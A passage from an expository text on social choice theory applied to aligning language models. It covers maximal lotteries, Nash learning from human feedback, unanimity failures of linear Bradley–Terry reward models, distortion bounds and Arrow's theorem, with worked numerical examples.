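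In a cycle with unequal majorities, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If 60% prefer a to b, 70% prefer b to c and 55% prefer c to a, the margins are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The lottery selects response a 57% of the time, b 14% and c 29%. Response a does well because its only loss, to c, is narrow.

Brandl and Brandt justify maximal lotteries by two consistency requirements. *Population-consistency* requires that if two groups of voters each choose the same lottery, the combined group must also choose it. *Composition-consistency* requires that the number of clones not affect the other candidates' chances, and that the clones divide their total probability as the rule would if they were the only candidates. Under some basic conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets both requirements. Random dictatorship meets the first but not the second,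 and no rule without lotteries can satisfy both population-consistency and independence of clones.

If there is a Condorcet winner, however, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In Profile 1 it always chooses a, as Copeland does, even though 45 annotators prefer b to a. If six of the annotators who prefer a to b changed their minds, it would always choose b. The maximal lottery represents disagreement only when the majorities form a cycle or tie, though people sometimes recommend lotteries for that purpose. Random dictatorship would give a 40% minority its preferred response 40% of the time. Xiao and colleagues propose a similar aim, **preference matching**, under which a 60–40 split should produce the two responses in the ratio 60 to 40. With more than two responses, a lottery can match all the pairwise shares only if the Bradley–Terry model fits them, so no lottery can do this for Profile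 1.

**Nash learning from human feedback** applies the idea of maximal lotteries to language models. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the share of annotators who prefer one of them. Two versions of the language model then compete by answering the same prompts, and training looks for a version that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

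max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Here π and π′ are the two versions, and P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that an annotator prefers a response from π to one from π′. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, the solution is the maximal lottery. Nobody can list all the responses that a real model might give, so developers approach the solution by self-play, training the model against responses from its earlier versions. They also penalise both versions for moving far from the starting model, as in RLHF, so the result is usually less extreme than the maximal lottery.

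This method preserves cycles that a single score would erase, but its result depends on the preference model. If that model is trained on comparisons from an unrepresentative group, the strongest strategy will reflect only that group's preferences.

### When everyone agrees

When annotators disagree, different rules can reasonably choose a or b. But if every annotator prefers one response to another, a reward model should surely give the preferred response the higher score. Voting theorists call this requirement **unanimity** or Pareto optimality. Borda satisfies it, and so does Bradley–Terry training when each response has its own score. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that Bradley–Terry training can violate it when scores must be linear in a response's features.

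In a variation on their example, 80 annotators like humour and detail equally, with weights of (1, 1). The other 20 dislike humour and don't care about detail, with weights of (−1, 0). Response d is almost a copy of c, with slightly less humour and slightly more detail.

| Response | Humour, detail | Score for the 80 | Score for the 20 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 | 1.79 |
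| b | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | 1.08 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | −0.01, 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

All 100 annotators prefer d to c, but the reward model scores c higher. The best-fitting weights are about 0.72 for humour and 0.36 for detail. The annotators split 80 to 20 on each of the other five pairs, and those pairs mostly determine the weights. The comparison of c with d has little influence because their features are nearly identical. With these weights, d's slightly lower humour reduces its score by more than its extra detail raises it.

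Hollender and Kraiczy describe the effect as a limited budget. Disagreement keeps the weights from growing without limit, because every increase in a score difference raises the loss from annotators who disagree. Common comparisons and comparisons between very different responses then have the most influence over how training allocates this budget.

The reward gap between c and d is so small that it would hardly affect the language model. The example shows that training doesn't guarantee unanimity, but it doesn't show that large violations are common. A linear reward on fixed features is also a special case, since developers often train the features along with the final layer.

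Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on their parameters. Two features and three voters are enough for this to happen, but the examples use more responses as the model becomes more flexible. The example for polynomials of degree k has k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. The result therefore doesn't show that a large model will fail on the few responses to a typical prompt.

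One repair is a version of Copeland's rule, designed by Ge and colleagues, that always produces a linear reward and respects unanimity, but it doesn't use the ordinary method of training by minimising a loss. Hollender and Kraiczy keep that method and change the data instead. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions. The reward can still fail to follow majority preferences, even when those preferences form a consistent ranking. Developers can't arrange real text this evenly, but they could get closer by collecting more comparisons of kinds that are rare in the data.

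### How much average utility a rule can lose

Unanimity and Condorcet consistency are requirements on rankings. We can also judge a rule by how well it serves people on average, taking into account how strongly they feel. Comparisons don't reveal this directly, so every rule will sometimes choose badly. **Distortion** measures how badly, as the ratio

best possible average utility / average utility under the rule,

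for the population in which this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that a rule may deliver only a fifth of the utility that was possible.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates this for alignment methods. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses x over y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where η measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. The model applies to each user separately, so it doesn't limit how much users can disagree. The rule has access to unlimited comparisons but not to the utilities.

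Even so, no rule can do well in every case if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose η = 10, and 4.8% of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0. The remaining users value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority almost always chooses a, while the majority chooses against it only slightly more than half the time. The two effects cancel and all pairs split 50–50, so no rule can identify a. Yet a has an average utility of 0.048, about five times that of any other response. With a long list of responses, a guess will almost certainly miss it.

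In general, with enough responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)).

Collecting several comparisons from each user doesn't remove this limit for most reasonable rules. It still applies to any rule under which a response that loses every majority contest gets at most an equal share of the probability.

Gölz and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries achieve this limit exactly. By definition, a maximal lottery wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against the response with the highest average utility. The logistic function is curved, but between utilities of 0 and 1 it stays below a straight-line bound, which gives

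0 ≤ (1/4) × (average utility of the lottery) − ℓ × (best average utility),

where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η. Dividing shows that the distortion is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D. The proof for Borda needs two bounds of this kind, so it gives D².

| η | Limit for any rule, achieved by maximal lotteries | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Borda's exact distortion is unknown, but for large η it is at least about η, roughly twice the limit. When people choose less reliably, the two rules have nearly the same guarantee. Inconsistent choices carry information about strength of preference, since someone who picks x 55% of the time probably cares less than someone who picks it 95% of the time. In the classical theory, where people always choose what they value more, Borda's distortion is infinite.

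RLHF can do much worse than Borda when the language model has to stay close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, a, b and c, in which almost all comparisons involve c, a response the starting model hardly ever gives. Training fits the scores of a and b mainly to how they do against c, and gets their order wrong. The penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the language model from switching to c, so it has to choose between a and b using the wrong scores. The distortion in such cases grows exponentially with η, and it has no limit if the developer can choose freely which pairs to compare. Nash learning keeps the guarantee of D in all these settings.

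This is a good argument for Nash learning, but it rests on worst cases. The exponential example requires the compared responses to differ greatly from what the starting model produces, but developers often sample them from that model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the starting model. Their bounds also assume that utility can be compared between people. Average utility can be high while a minority does badly, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies guarantees for groups.

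### Arrow's theorem

Each rule so far has given up something, and Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is unavoidable for rules that return a ranking. With three or more candidates, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It returns a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties, whatever rankings the voters hold.
- If everyone prefers x to y, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y. This is **independence of irrelevant alternatives**.
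- No single voter's strict preferences always prevail.

Borda violates independence. Suppose everyone in Profile 1 moves c to the bottom, so that 55 annotators rank a b c and 45 rank b a c. Nobody has changed their mind about a and b, but a now leads b by 1.55 to 1.45. Copeland's rule also violates independence. If 10 of the annotators who rank a b c in the original Profile 1 move c to the top, c beats a by 55 to 45, the majorities form a cycle, and a and b tie. Following each pairwise majority satisfies independence, but it doesn't always return a ranking.

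A reward model's scores rank the responses, so Arrow's theorem still applies even though the model outputs numbers. The theorem doesn't apply to rules that return lotteries, because lotteries aren't rankings. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to probabilities. Others may prefer to give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. Where people place c relative to a and b may be evidence of how strongly they feel about a versus b, and a supporter of Borda would want to use it.

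Arrow also assumes that voters may hold any ranking, which need not be true of annotators. If responses differ only in length, and each annotator has an ideal length and prefers the closer of any two responses on the same side of it, then an odd number of annotators can't produce a majority cycle. Duncan Black showed this in 1948. Among three such responses, nobody ranks the one of middle length last. Profile 1 doesn't fit this pattern, because each of its responses is last for somebody, but its majorities still form a ranking.

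Linear social choice also limits the possible rankings, but usually not enough to avoid Arrow's theorem. If responses have a single feature, majority rule meets all of Arrow's other conditions. But a language model has many features, and these rarely exclude any ranking of the short lists that annotators see. Arrow's assumption that every ranking is possible is therefore realistic for such lists, although annotators who mostly agree may never produce the combinations of rankings that make majority rule fail.
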